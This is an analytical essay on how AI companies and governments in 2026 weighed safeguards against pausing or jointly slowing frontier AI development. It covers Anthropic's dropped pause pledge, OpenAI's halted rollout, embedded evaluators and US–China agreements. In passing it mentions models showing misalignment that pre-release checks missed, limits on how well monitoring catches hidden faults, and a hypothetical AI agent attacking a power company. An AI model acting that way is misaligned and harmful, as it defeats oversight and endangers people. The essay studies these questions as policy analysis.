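OpenAI relied on defences instead of holding Astra back. Its policy barred it from releasing the model without adequate safeguards, and it judged that its safeguards were good enough. But on 28 September, it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

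### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios reports that Anthropic credited its guardrails with preventing behaviour that might require a pause. No other developer has come as close to saying that it decided against slowing down because it had safeguards.

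Anthropic based its confidence on its models' behaviour as well as its defences. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model had a known fault, but considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the fault were severe and nobody had noticed it. A company that thinks its models are well behaved has less reason to pause, even if its defences are mediocre.

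Later evidence suggests that Anthropic was somewhat overconfident. In September, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its models had shown in the incidents. Outside scrutiny of its August argument was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

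Even though it felt protected, Anthropic did not reject restraint in general. It stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. On 31 August, it said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Three months later, it announced the delay to its next model. Anthropic apparently concluded from its safeguards that it could safely continue for the time being, but not that an agreement was unnecessary.

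### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

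The new policy relies on published risk reports and a list of safety goals. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to automate the search for weaknesses in the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The automated search had to find them at least as well as the hundreds of outside testers whom Anthropic rewards for doing so. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and reported that it had met the goal in October 2026.

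The exception for close competitors suggests that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it feared falling behind, even though on paper the change replaces restraint with defence. It might have dropped the pledge without any new defences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reports a later remark that fits this explanation. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, Anthropic said in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place".

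Fear of falling behind is also a reason to want a joint limit, and Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. It weakened its promise to stop unilaterally, then campaigned for a joint slowdown.

### Who wanted to slow down together

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Axios says that all the frontier companies signed it, but Anthropic says its signatories were some of its senior leaders and many of its employees. Their signatures don't bind the company.

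Amodei's September essay was more specific. He asked companies to leave more time between an advance in capabilities and its release, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026). He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, with access similar to that of employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of development.
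- The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step, a defence that is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. For now, there is no joint limit for these evaluators to verify.

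In his November sequel, Amodei sets out five principles for American legislation. Three are defences, covering risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast AI systems improve themselves and how fast the frontier as a whole advances. He presents the five as a package, so he evidently doesn't expect the defences to make the limits unnecessary. However, a legislature could pass only the defences, which AI companies would probably find easier to accept than the limits.

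People who opposed a slowdown gave different reasons. George Kurtz cited defences, which his company CrowdStrike sells, among other reasons. Donald Trump cited the race with China. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not claim that the United States was well enough protected to race safely.

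It is harder to find anyone who gave profit as their reason for refusing. Companies have little to gain by giving that reason, so its absence from their statements is weak evidence about their motives.

### What governments accepted

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are forms of monitoring, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

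Trump might have signed the accord as a substitute for a limit he would otherwise have accepted, or because he was never going to accept one. His earlier statements favour the second explanation. If so, the accord did not make a limit less likely, and its auditors might eventually help to check compliance with one imposed by a later government.

The United States and China also chose defences that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes similar statements from the two governments. They agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next due by November, and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

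Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement limits how armed forces use AI, not how capable they make it, so it too counts as a defence. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Nobody appears to have reported a separate session of the planned talks.

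China has responded to the calls for a slowdown by offering to cooperate on safety. Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He did not offer to limit China's AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

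China would have reason to refuse a joint limit even if it had no defences. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips a few days before the summit, and Amodei wants such controls to continue. From Beijing's point of view, holding both countries to the same speed limit while China has less access to chips could preserve the American lead.

The incident channel could still make restraint easier. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, for example, the US government could explain that it had not ordered the attack, and the two governments would be less likely to retaliate and abandon their talks. But the channel would not reveal whether either government was secretly developing a more powerful model.

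### Other explanations for the same conduct

Competition can explain much of what the companies did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If a company expects its rivals to reach the same capabilities soon, a long pause gives it little safety, regardless of its defences. It would keep its pauses short and resume as soon as it could justify doing so.

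The companies also had to think about their staff and investors. Several senior people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Investors might dislike a serious accident and a long delay about equally. A brief pause that ended with a list of new safeguards would have suited either company even if it thought the danger was small.

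These explanations are easier to separate from the effect of defences in the restarts than in the refusals. When OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, it faced much the same rivals as earlier in the month, and the main change it reported was in its safeguards. That suggests the safeguards affected its decision. But the disadvantage of waiting also grew with each week of delay, so OpenAI might have restarted at about that time even with weaker safeguards.

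The public record probably understates how often better defences make companies less willing to slow down. A company that never considers a pause because it feels safe has nothing to announce, and Anthropic discussed the question in August partly because the incidents had led people to ask. Companies that resume work may also overstate the role of safeguards, because it sounds better to say that their systems are now secure than that their rivals were catching up.
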